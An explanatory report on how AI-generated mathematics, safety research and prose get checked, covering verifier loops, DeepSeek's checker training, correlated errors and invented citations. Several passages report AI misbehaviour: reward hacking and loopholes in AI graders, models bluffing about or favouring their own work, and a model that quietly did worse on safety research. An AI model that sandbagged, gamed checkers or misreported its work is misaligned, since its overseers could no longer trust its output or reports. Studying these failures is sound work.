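Naming a responsible person doesn't ensure that they have read the work. Cosme Llópez proposes software that labels every AI contribution with the person it was made for, as in "Claude, for Ada". In the current prototype, a person must approve each result. Llópez acknowledges that this approval becomes a bottleneck, but also that a group can't trust its results if nobody approves any. The proposal grew out of an experiment in which agents formalized a student's whole bachelor's thesis and part of a research paper in parallel over a couple of nights. The student and supervisor report that they haven't yet checked the formalizations in detail.

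### Limiting how much people can submit

In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 papers, about twice as many as two years earlier, which led to almost 9,000 support requests for its staff and volunteer moderators. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a stricter submission limit for everyone from 1 October and called it a stopgap while arXiv works out better rules and tools. According to a critical post by Avasthi (2026), each person can submit two papers a month and have three active at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total.

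Counting rejections toward the limit gives people a reason to send only their better papers. But the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not its co-authors, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

Submissions to the preprint server rose again in October, to 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by less than 1%. One month is too little to show whether the author cap slowed the growth.

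Avasthi objects that arXiv is now setting the pace of science by how much time its moderators have. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may produce three good papers in a month, but the limit applies equally to them and to someone who submits three bad ones. The objection has merit, but moderators who can't keep up delay everyone's papers, including the good ones. The limit also doesn't affect work that people post elsewhere, such as the 722 manuscripts OpenAI put on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

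### Expert committees and paid reviewers

OpenAI changed its approach later in October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "raw research data" and says that OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. The Yang–Mills committee was one of these groups. Another is checking OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. Its leaders include two of the three people who proposed the hypothesis. 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that they insist their involvement isn't a certification, and that others must be able to reconstruct and challenge the result.

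The Yang–Mills committee caught problems that mattered, but it would be hard to set up a similar committee for hundreds of results. A month after the announcement, its five eminent members had assessed one of OpenAI's submissions. They kept the proofs private while they checked them, which caused a good deal of controversy. On 25 November they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed. Other researchers have since sent in their own work on the theory, and Douglas and colleagues say they can't promise to review all of it.

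Paying reviewers can persuade somewhat more people to review. Cotton and colleagues (2025) offered $250 to some reviewers at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*. Roughly half of the invitations with an offer led to a review, compared with about four in ten without one, and the paid reviews were no better. Payment won't help much, though, if only a handful of people understand the subject.

Careful review would also cost more than the work under review. A specialist paid $100 an hour costs $4,000 for a week spent on one result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing behind each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000. It seems fair for the company that produces the results to pay for the review. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. But reviewers may find it awkward to reject the work of a company that pays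 them, so the money should go through a journal or a professional society.

### Checking a random sample

If people can't read everything, they can check a random sample. Suppose experts chose 50 of the 722 manuscripts at random, checked them perfectly and found nothing wrong. They could then be 95% confident that no more than about 40 of the 722 were wrong, but they wouldn't know which ones.

The result is much weaker if the experts miss things. If they had only a 30% chance of noticing that a manuscript was wrong, similar to the *BMJ* reviewers' chance of noticing a major error, finding nothing in 50 manuscripts would be consistent with about 140 wrong ones. To interpret a sample in which they found nothing, experts therefore need to know how often they notice errors. They could estimate this as Godlee and colleagues did, by having someone slip a few manuscripts with known errors into the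 sample.

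## AI systems as checkers of AI output

People can't read most of what AI systems now write, and they miss many of the errors in what they do read. Another AI system can read almost any amount of it. Developers therefore build an AI checker into many systems that write proofs in ordinary prose, and the checker's results determine which proofs people see.

### How the loop works

Aletheia, the Google DeepMind system that attempted the First Proof questions, works without a proof assistant. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe its three parts, which all run on the Gemini language model but have different jobs:

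1. A generator writes a solution.
2. A verifier reads it and gives one of three verdicts, which Google DeepMind (2026) sets out in a flowchart: correct, minor fixes needed, or critically flawed.
3. A correct solution goes to the user. If it needs minor fixes, a reviser makes them and the new version goes back to the verifier. If it is critically flawed, the generator starts again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts, in which case it returns no solution.

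Feng and colleagues found that a model recognised flaws it had missed while writing a solution, once they separated the finished solution from the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long train of thought makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. Rethlas, a similar system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, therefore gives the generator access to its earlier attempts but uses a fresh verifier each time, which sees only the proof and its references.

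The loop also lets the system decline to answer. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, but over 82% of those solutions were right. A mathematician with little time for checking may find such a system more useful than one that answers everything.

Mistakes by the verifier matter more in long projects, where later work builds on results it has accepted. In Danus, a larger system from the same group as Rethlas, several AI workers submit small results to a shared collection, and only the verifier can admit them. During one five-day run it admitted 3,157 results, and the final theorem relied on 499 of them. If each admitted result independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all 499 were right would be 61%. At one in a hundred, it would be under 1%. When someone finds a bad result, Danus removes it along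 with everything that depends on it.

### How DeepSeek trained a checker

Researchers have trained AI checkers for years, first to choose among answers to school mathematics problems and later to find bugs in code. In prover-verifier games, they trained one model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. They sometimes also trained it to argue for wrong answers, so that the checker would learn to reject them.

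*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs. Developers often train mathematical models by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts marked a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a second model to mark the same proofs. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the expert's, so it received 1 for matching the expert and 0.5 for a mark that was off by 0.5.

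This reward had a loophole. A checker that gave a bad proof 0 earned the full reward even if the fault it described didn't exist. DeepSeek trained a third model, called a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the checker's criticisms, and closed the loophole by multiplying the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's marks stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier itself gave these ratings, so part of the rise may only mean that the checker had learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rated highly.

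DeepSeek then used the finished checker to train the generator, which had to write a proof and grade it. Without this training, the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the checker easily found faults. The checker's grade for the proof made up 76% of the reward, and the other 24% depended on how well the generator had assessed its own proof. The generator could therefore receive 0.24 out of 1 for a worthless proof if it accurately explained why the proof failed, but it received nothing if it called that proof perfect.

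As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the checker needed new examples. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek produced these without human markers. The checker read each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every fault it reported. A proof counted as correct if no reported fault survived this review. This is the riskiest step, because a flawed proof is labelled "correct" if the checker misses the flaw in every reading, and the next version of the checker is then trained to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

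For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the final proofs, so the score doesn't depend on the AI checker's own grades. However, competition problems have fairly short solutions that use standard mathematics, and AI checkers have been less successful with research.

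### What Aletheia's checker passed on 700 Erdős problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open on the Erdős website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports the failures as well as the successes and, on Tao's advice, presents the full figures prominently.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
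| Answers that the AI checker passed | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Answers that were correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Answers that were correct and addressed the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 accepted answers that people could mark, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. The share rises to 93.5% if you also count correct answers to the wrong question. The checker still saved a great deal of work by removing about 70% of the problems, but people had to sort through about 15 accepted answers for each useful one. Mathematicians from other specialities first cut the list to 27, and specialists examined those carefully.

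The 68.5% figure is not the checker's false-pass rate. That rate can't be calculated because the study doesn't report how many wrong drafts the checker rejected. Most of the problems were probably too hard for Aletheia, so even a good checker might have accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

The 50 correct but useless answers are a different kind of failure. Nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions, so it sometimes took a technical term, such as "convolution", in another accepted sense. In other cases the website had copied a problem wrongly or Erdős had misstated it. Feng and colleagues noticed that when a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even when an expert would have seen at once that it wasn't the intended one. The checker worked from the same wording, so it was unlikely to reject these answers.

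Finding out whether the 13 useful answers were new took longer than checking the proofs. At one point the team counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five in the January paper and four in a later one as people found earlier solutions. One "open" problem was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. The experts thought none of the remaining solutions was worth a research paper on its own.

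### How newer checkers compare

Two months later, Aletheia did much better on First Proof. In two runs with newer versions of Gemini, it returned 12 answers, three of which failed according to a majority of expert opinions. One had a critical flaw, one was inadequate and one misread the question. The false-pass share was 25%, counting the misreading. A better checker probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because mathematicians had already solved the First Proof questions, and more of the drafts were probably right to begin with.

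Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested checkers on 21 First Proof solutions that experts had already judged. An ordinary AI check missed two of the ten wrong proofs, both of which made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous. Sun then had the AI write out every step in more detail and justify each outside result it used. This stricter check rejected all ten wrong proofs but also failed to verify three of the 11 correct ones. One relied on a property that specialists in the area take for granted, which the AI did not assume. Because the test included only ten wrong proofs, a checker that misses up to a quarter of wrong proofs could plausibly have rejected them all.

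Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on a larger set in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They tested OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another validates them, on 94 research-level proofs. They deliberately used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker, and allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the correct proofs. When one model voted 16 times on each proof, 64% of the wrong proofs still passed. With OSVerify, 42% passed, and 38% after further training.

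Even a filter with such poor rates saves experts a lot of reading. If 5% of the candidates are correct, an expert without a filter has to read 20 proofs on average to find a correct one. The voting method reduces this to about 14, and the trained version of OSVerify reduces it to between eight and nine. The researchers set each method's cut-off using correct proofs from the same test, so the savings would probably be somewhat smaller on new work.

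Pass rates are very weak evidence of correctness when no expert has checked the answers. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), GPT models attempted 200 conjectures from a random sample of recent papers. They proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and fresh copies of the same models approved 84% of these. The researchers didn't ask experts to verify them, so the high pass rate may reflect good answers or lenient reviewers. The newer models still exploited loose wording. One offered a graph with a single point as a "literal counterexample", though whoever posed the conjecture had probably never meant to include such a case.

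### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Asking several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might choose them too. But the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them, so using another company's model may help less as models improve.

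Models also tend to favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could often tell their own writing from other text. As models were trained to recognise their own writing better, they favoured it more. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own. These experiments used models that are now old and didn't involve research proofs, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

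GPT-6 Astra Pro, the strongest model Jenne and colleagues used, proposed 17 resolutions to conjectures that the weaker models had failed to resolve. A new copy of Astra approved all 17. They may all be correct, but the copy would also have approved them if it had missed the same errors as the original.

Suppose that half of a set of proofs are correct, and that a checker passes 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A proof that passes has an 83% chance of being correct. If a second checker has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, a proof that passes both has a 96% chance. If the second checker instead passes 70% of the wrong proofs that the first passed, the chance rises only to 87%. These two checkers will also agree more often than independent ones would, which makes their verdict look more convincing than it is.

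In one case in the *Notes*, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof for a mathematician's manuscript, and OSVerify found a major error that a review by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof, so three clean reviews by the same company's models had given little assurance that the proof was correct.

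Asking the same model to check a proof more times has a similar limit. Nie and colleagues found that extra votes soon stopped helping, because they only gave a more precise estimate of how often that model would reject the proof. If the model usually accepts a particular mistake, adding votes won't catch it.

Asking the model to judge a single suspected fault instead of a whole proof helped more. Nie and colleagues found that the same model ranked a random wrong proof as more suspicious than a random correct one about 68% of the time, but ranked a fatal fault above a minor or imaginary one about 90% of the time. This result is the main reason for OSVerify's design, although the validator can only judge faults that the other agent has proposed.

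### Reward hacking and the case for AI graders

In the Stanford keynote, Tao considered whether AI graders could take over the parts of a referee's job that Lean can't do, such as judging whether a proof is understandable or important. He thought reward hacking ruled out AI graders as the main defence, and that they could at best be "an additional filter".

AI graders have loopholes, as AlphaEvolve's scoring programs did. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theory, cites research in which AI judges rewarded solvers for making up algebra to reach the conclusion they wanted. Some of the false derivations got nearly perfect scores.

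A rule meant to make checking stricter can also cause problems. Rethlas requires its generator to quote in full every outside theorem it uses. One proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, so the generator cited a survey it could quote instead. The quotation satisfied the rule, but the theorem in the survey didn't include the part that the proof relied on.

There is still a good case for giving AI graders a bigger role than Tao allows. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. It found a mathematical mistake in every one, and OpenAI's own models had missed them all. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived after corrections. DeepSeek trained its generator directly against an AI checker, which should have been ideal for reward hacking, yet experts gave its Putnam proofs almost full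 marks. Without AI graders, hundreds of manuscripts would realistically go unread.

In these examples, AI graders seem very good at finding reasons to reject or correct a proof, and an expert can confirm a specific mistake without trusting the system that found it. But a checker used as the main defence must also be reliable when it accepts a proof, and the evidence for that is much weaker. DeepSeek's results come from competition problems, and most of what Aletheia's checker accepted on the Erdős problems was wrong. Tao therefore seems right about acceptance, but "additional filter" understates the value of a tool that found errors in 11 out of 11 papers.

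AI graders may become reliable enough to change this. Idrissi accepts that mathematicians should rely on them more if good evidence shows that they make fewer mistakes than people on particular tasks. But he asks how anyone would know that a system was still reliable after people stopped checking it. An update, a new subject or a different selection of problems could change its error rate, so experts would have to keep auditing some of the accepted work, even if the grader had an excellent record.

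### AI safety research as a test

Safety research is a demanding test of using AI to check AI output, because AI companies want AI to do much of this research and mistakes could do serious harm. Results so far depend heavily on whether researchers can measure success.

AI has done very well on problems where results can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could try a method, look at the score and try again, much as AlphaEvolve does with mathematical objects.

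If a method lowers a model's score on a test for deception, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to avoid only the kinds of deception that the test detects. Someone has to decide whether the test is good enough and which failures are worth testing for in larger models.

AI has been much worse at that sort of judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would average 50% but score 60% or more about 4% of the time, so it isn't certain that even the best model had any skill. The human figure also suggests that the task is hard and some labels are debatable.

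Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had become much better at mathematics and programming by then, so progress in those areas doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge of research plans. On this evidence, an AI system that generated a thousand safety proposals and picked the ones it rated highest would be choosing almost at random.

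All of this assumes that the AI is trying to do the work well, which may not be true. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Checking by a copy of such a model would be even less reassuring, since the copy might be unwilling to report the faults. Researchers could test for this by planting the same errors in two matched pieces of work, describing one as safety research and the other as ordinary programming, and comparing how many errors the checker reports in each.

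## Writing: checking claims and citations

Almost all research reaches other people as prose, which a formal proof checker can't verify. To check it, someone has to divide the text into separate claims, find and read the source for each one, and decide whether the source supports the claim.

Suppose an AI system writes these two sentences and cites Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, an article from the nonprofit Free Law Project:

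In 2023 a Manhattan judge punished two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts around the world have since issued over 2,000 decisions about AI fabrications, most of them involving lawyers.

There are four main claims here: a Manhattan judge punished two lawyers in 2023, ChatGPT had invented cases in their brief, courts have since issued over 2,000 such decisions, and most of those involved lawyers. The article exists, is on the right subject and supports the first three claims. The fourth is wrong, because Hicks writes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, while over 800 involve lawyers.

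The article is roughly 1,000 words long and takes about four minutes to read. If finding the article takes a minute and comparing each claim with it takes another minute, the whole check takes nine minutes. An AI system writes the two sentences in seconds. A person writing them from the article might also have needed nine minutes, but would have spent much of that time reading the source and would have been less likely to make the mistake about lawyers. When AI writes the draft, the checker has to do all of that reading.

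Longer texts contain many claims. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) had a model split 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none longer than 320 characters, into 89,300 single facts, or about nine per passage. At that rate, a 1,000-word article contains at least 170 facts, and checking them at a minute each would take nearly three hours. The model can also make mistakes when it splits a passage. When people compared 1,880 of these facts with the original passages, they kept only 955. However, the researchers had chosen those 1,880 because they seemed to contradict something, so they probably included more garbled facts than a random sample would.

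### Real sources that don't support the text

Wiki Education runs programmes that bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) describes what staff found when they checked AI-written articles against their sources. Pangram's AI detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles created in the programmes since 2022, and about half the staff spent a month reviewing those 178.

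They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real, relevant-looking source for information it didn't contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. A program that only checked whether the sources exist would have caught about 12 articles and passed more than 100 that failed verification.

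Some of the unsupported sentences may be true. Wiki Education gives no comparable figure for articles that the detector did not flag, so ordinary student carelessness could explain some of the failures. It probably doesn't explain an article in which almost every citation is wrong. The flagged articles date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. At the time, Wiki Education concluded that its staff would spend far more time verifying AI-written articles than they would researching and writing the articles themselves.

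Wiki Education has since moved much of the checking to the people who add the text. According to its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff remove text flagged by an AI detector from live articles and ask the contributor to quote the paragraph behind each claim. The quotation makes a claim easier to check, because a reader can compare two short passages instead of searching a whole source. The flagged share of what students add has fallen to just above 10%, from a peak in spring 2025. However, some students may have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much the detector misses.

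### Wikipedia's rules and the search for contradictions

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteer editors adopted a rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The previous rule had banned only using them to write new articles from scratch, as Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use AI for translation. They may also ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, as long as a person reviews the edits and the model adds no content. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that AI-related reports were overwhelming editors. German Wikipedia had already adopted a broad ban in February, with support from almost two-thirds of participants, according to heise online's *Wikipedia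 bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

These rules restrict using AI to write articles but leave room for using it as a critic, since a critic adds no text. Semnani and colleagues built such a critic, CLAIRE. It takes a fact from one article, searches the rest of Wikipedia for relevant passages, clarifies ambiguous names and technical terms, and scores how likely it is that something contradicts the fact. An editor then reads the evidence and decides. In one example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere on Wikipedia dated the title to 1492, the year he was born.

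CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them contradicted something else on Wikipedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, and the true share is probably higher because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. Nearly half of its flags were false alarms, but people had to examine 44 facts instead of 700. In a separate test, eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice, including search engines and chatbots. That test was small, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several contradictions.

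A contradiction shows that at least one passage is wrong, but an editor has to consult the sources to find out which. CLAIRE also can't find an error that appears in only one place, or one that every article repeats.

### Invented references in research papers

An invented reference should be one of the easiest errors to catch, because you only have to search for the title. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain after its editors noticed references they couldn't verify. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the commentary's authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of ID numbers from PubMed, a medical database, and asked it to turn them into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references it produced could not be found in public databases. The authors had the correct ID numbers but didn't check the references against them.

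Expert reviewers miss these references too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, about 1% of the papers it scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found about 300 papers with such references among 17,842 from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. At SIGCSE, one of the conferences it covered, the number rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

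Two much larger audits disagree about how common the problem is. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references always fail to match, so they counted only failures above the pre-ChatGPT rate. For 2025 alone, they estimated 146,932 invented references in papers from four large collections. Most of the affected papers had only a few, which suggests that many authors had accepted some AI suggestions without checking them.

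The other audit, published in *The Lancet*, covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers. 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, interviewed its leader, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. His team found that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. For the same archive of biomedical papers, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references were fabricated by August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is almost 1,400 per 10,000 papers, more than 20 times the Topaz team's figure for early 2026.

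The gap is probably due largely to the audits' different methods. Topaz's team tried to identify individual fabrications and separate them from slips and formatting problems, so it may have missed many. The excess in the other audit could include real papers whose titles an AI system had garbled. Both audits found a steep rise, but neither figure is reliable enough to quote alone.

### Invented cases in court filings

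Courts have the best public record of people being caught using false material produced by AI. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

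The number of cases Charlotin logs each quarter has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. But his database covers only material that a court noticed, and the remaining errors may be harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

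Free Law Project offers a free tool that looks up whether a case exists, and developers can use a version that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. As Hicks points out, this doesn't show whether the case supports the lawyer's argument, so someone has to read it. A third kind of error is relying on a real case that a later court has overturned. Detecting that usually requires a paid legal database.

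### Whether anyone has a reason to check

Even an easy check won't catch errors if nobody has a reason to make it. Reviewers get no credit for looking up references, and journals have traditionally assumed that authors cite papers that exist. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. In Topaz's audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

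In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers learned of the invented citations only after the court had raised the matter, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Yet lawyers have an obvious reason to look for fake cases in an opponent's brief, since finding one could discredit the whole argument. In another case, the court said it expected all parties to report such errors. Lawyers may still be used to citations that could be misleading but almost certainly referred to real cases.

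Topaz used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that these systems invent references, checked the citations himself. A journal editor still found a fake one that he had missed.

It would be better to have a program check every submission, so that checking doesn't depend on someone having a reason to look. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they already do this and had found no invented references in their published papers, as 李 and 梅 report. But it takes more work than it sounds. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, the first search failed to match about 5% of references. At that rate, a paper with 50 references would have two or three unmatched ones, usually because the title was badly extracted or the source wasn't in the databases. An editor who sees enough of these false alarms may start ignoring them.

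### How often current models guess

How much a draft needs checking also depends on how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, measures this with a "hallucination rate", the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. In fall 2026 the rate was 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor.

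Astra's 51% guess rate applies only to facts it doesn't know, not to everything it writes. Suppose a draft needs 100 facts as hard as those in the test, and the model knows 79 of them, matching the accuracy of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. With a guess rate of 51%, about 11 of the other 21 facts would be wrong. With a rate of 4%, only about one would be wrong, and the writer would see around 20 gaps to fill. The second draft looks worse but is much safer, because the writer knows where to start looking.

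A low guess rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The main problem on Wikipedia was citations that didn't support their sentences, and the test also provides little evidence about whether a model makes that error.

Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for different things. OpenAI gave a rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% later that day (Fortune, 2026). Comparing models' rates requires knowing what each one is a percentage of.

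### AI as drafter or as critic

Suppose a text makes 100 claims that need a source. If AI drafts it and 20 claims lack support, a person who checks all 100 and catches 90% of the unsupported ones will miss two. At five minutes a claim, this takes over eight hours. Now suppose a person drafts the text from the sources and makes five unsupported claims. An AI critic that catches three of them will also miss two. If only a fifth of the critic's objections are sound, the writer has 15 to consider, which takes 75 minutes at five minutes each.

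These numbers are invented. The second writer also has to spend hours reading the sources, so the total time may be no shorter. But that writer ends up knowing the subject and can quickly dismiss a bad objection, as GiveWell's researchers did. The person checking the AI draft may well catch fewer than nine in ten faults, because people tend to accept an AI's answer too readily.

Wiki Education tried the second arrangement with seven university classes in fall 2025. Students used AI to find sources, spot gaps in existing articles and compare their drafts with a list of requirements. In 87% of the 102 survey responses, students said AI had helped, and none reported using it to draft their text. The survey measured only students' opinions, so it can't show whether their articles contained fewer errors.

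AI drafting makes more sense when the writer knows the material well enough to spot a mistake on sight, or when the text contains few facts, as in a cover letter. It would also make more sense if the AI supplied an exact quotation for every claim, because a program could confirm that the quotation appears in the source and the writer would only have to judge whether it supports the claim. The writer would still need to check the surrounding text occasionally, since an accurate quotation can mislead if the next sentence contradicts it.

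### Argument, emphasis and tone

A text can pass all of these checks and still be bad. Hicks describes a test that the company Harvey ran on AI-written legal briefs, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Looking up the citations would not reveal these mistakes, and finding them takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

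Emphasis is even harder to check, because it depends on what the writer chose to include. An article could report that Charlotin has found 2,334 court cases involving AI fabrications, or it could report his opinion that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Either would be accurate, but they would give readers opposite impressions. The choice of references can also be lopsided. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that in papers with invented references, even the real ones favoured researchers who were already prominent. Each of those real references would pass a check, but someone who knows the field might notice whose work was missing.

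The writer may be the only person who can judge tone. One student in Wiki Education's survey asked a chatbot to make a draft more casual, then threw the result away because it didn't sound like the student's writing or capture what they were trying to say. Another reader might have noticed the change in voice, but only the student knew what the draft was meant to say.

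## Whether verified results that nobody understands are enough

Mathematicians used to expect anyone who announced a proof to understand it. They can no longer assume this, because an AI system can write a proof and a proof-checking kernel can accept it before anyone can explain it. In his Stanford keynote, Tao predicted that problems people care about would soon have solutions that nobody could give a talk on. He proposed that a solution should count as finished only when somebody has presented the proof and taken questions from an audience. He counts an AI proof that passes every other check but fails this test as two-thirds of a proof.

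Tao explains the missing third by distinguishing a project's explicit goal from its implicit ones. The explicit goal is the one people state, such as proving a conjecture. The implicit goals are things they also want but never had to ask for, such as digesting the proof, for instance by connecting it to earlier work, and making the project's authors and readers better at solving problems. An AI system told to prove a theorem may meet only the explicit goal.

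Klowden and Tao call a proof "odorless" if it reads well and may even pass a formal check but gives far less insight than a reader would expect. Asking an AI system to improve the exposition helps a little. When someone at Stanford asked whether developers could use human feedback to train AI to digest proofs, Tao said no. He expected the training to produce papers that look like explanations but emphasise the wrong things.

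### The unit distance counterexample

The best example of successful digestion so far concerns a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If you place *n* points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? On a large square grid with spacing 1, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs. More pairs are 5 apart. Most points have four others at that distance along the rows and columns, and another eight at an angle because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes 1 gives about 6*n* pairs.

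Erdős used distances with many more such combinations, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing with *n*, though very slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed ε above zero, he expected every large enough set of *n* points to have at most *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> pairs.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a simplified proof a few pages long, with their reflections on it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model's construction extends Erdős's grid. You can treat the grid's points as complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these with numbers from larger systems, in which each number has many complex coordinates instead of one.

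Some of these systems contain a great many numbers whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. Adding one of these numbers to a point moves the point by a distance of 1 in every coordinate. So if you take all the points of such a system within a bounded region and keep only one coordinate of each, you get a set in the plane with many pairs at distance 1.

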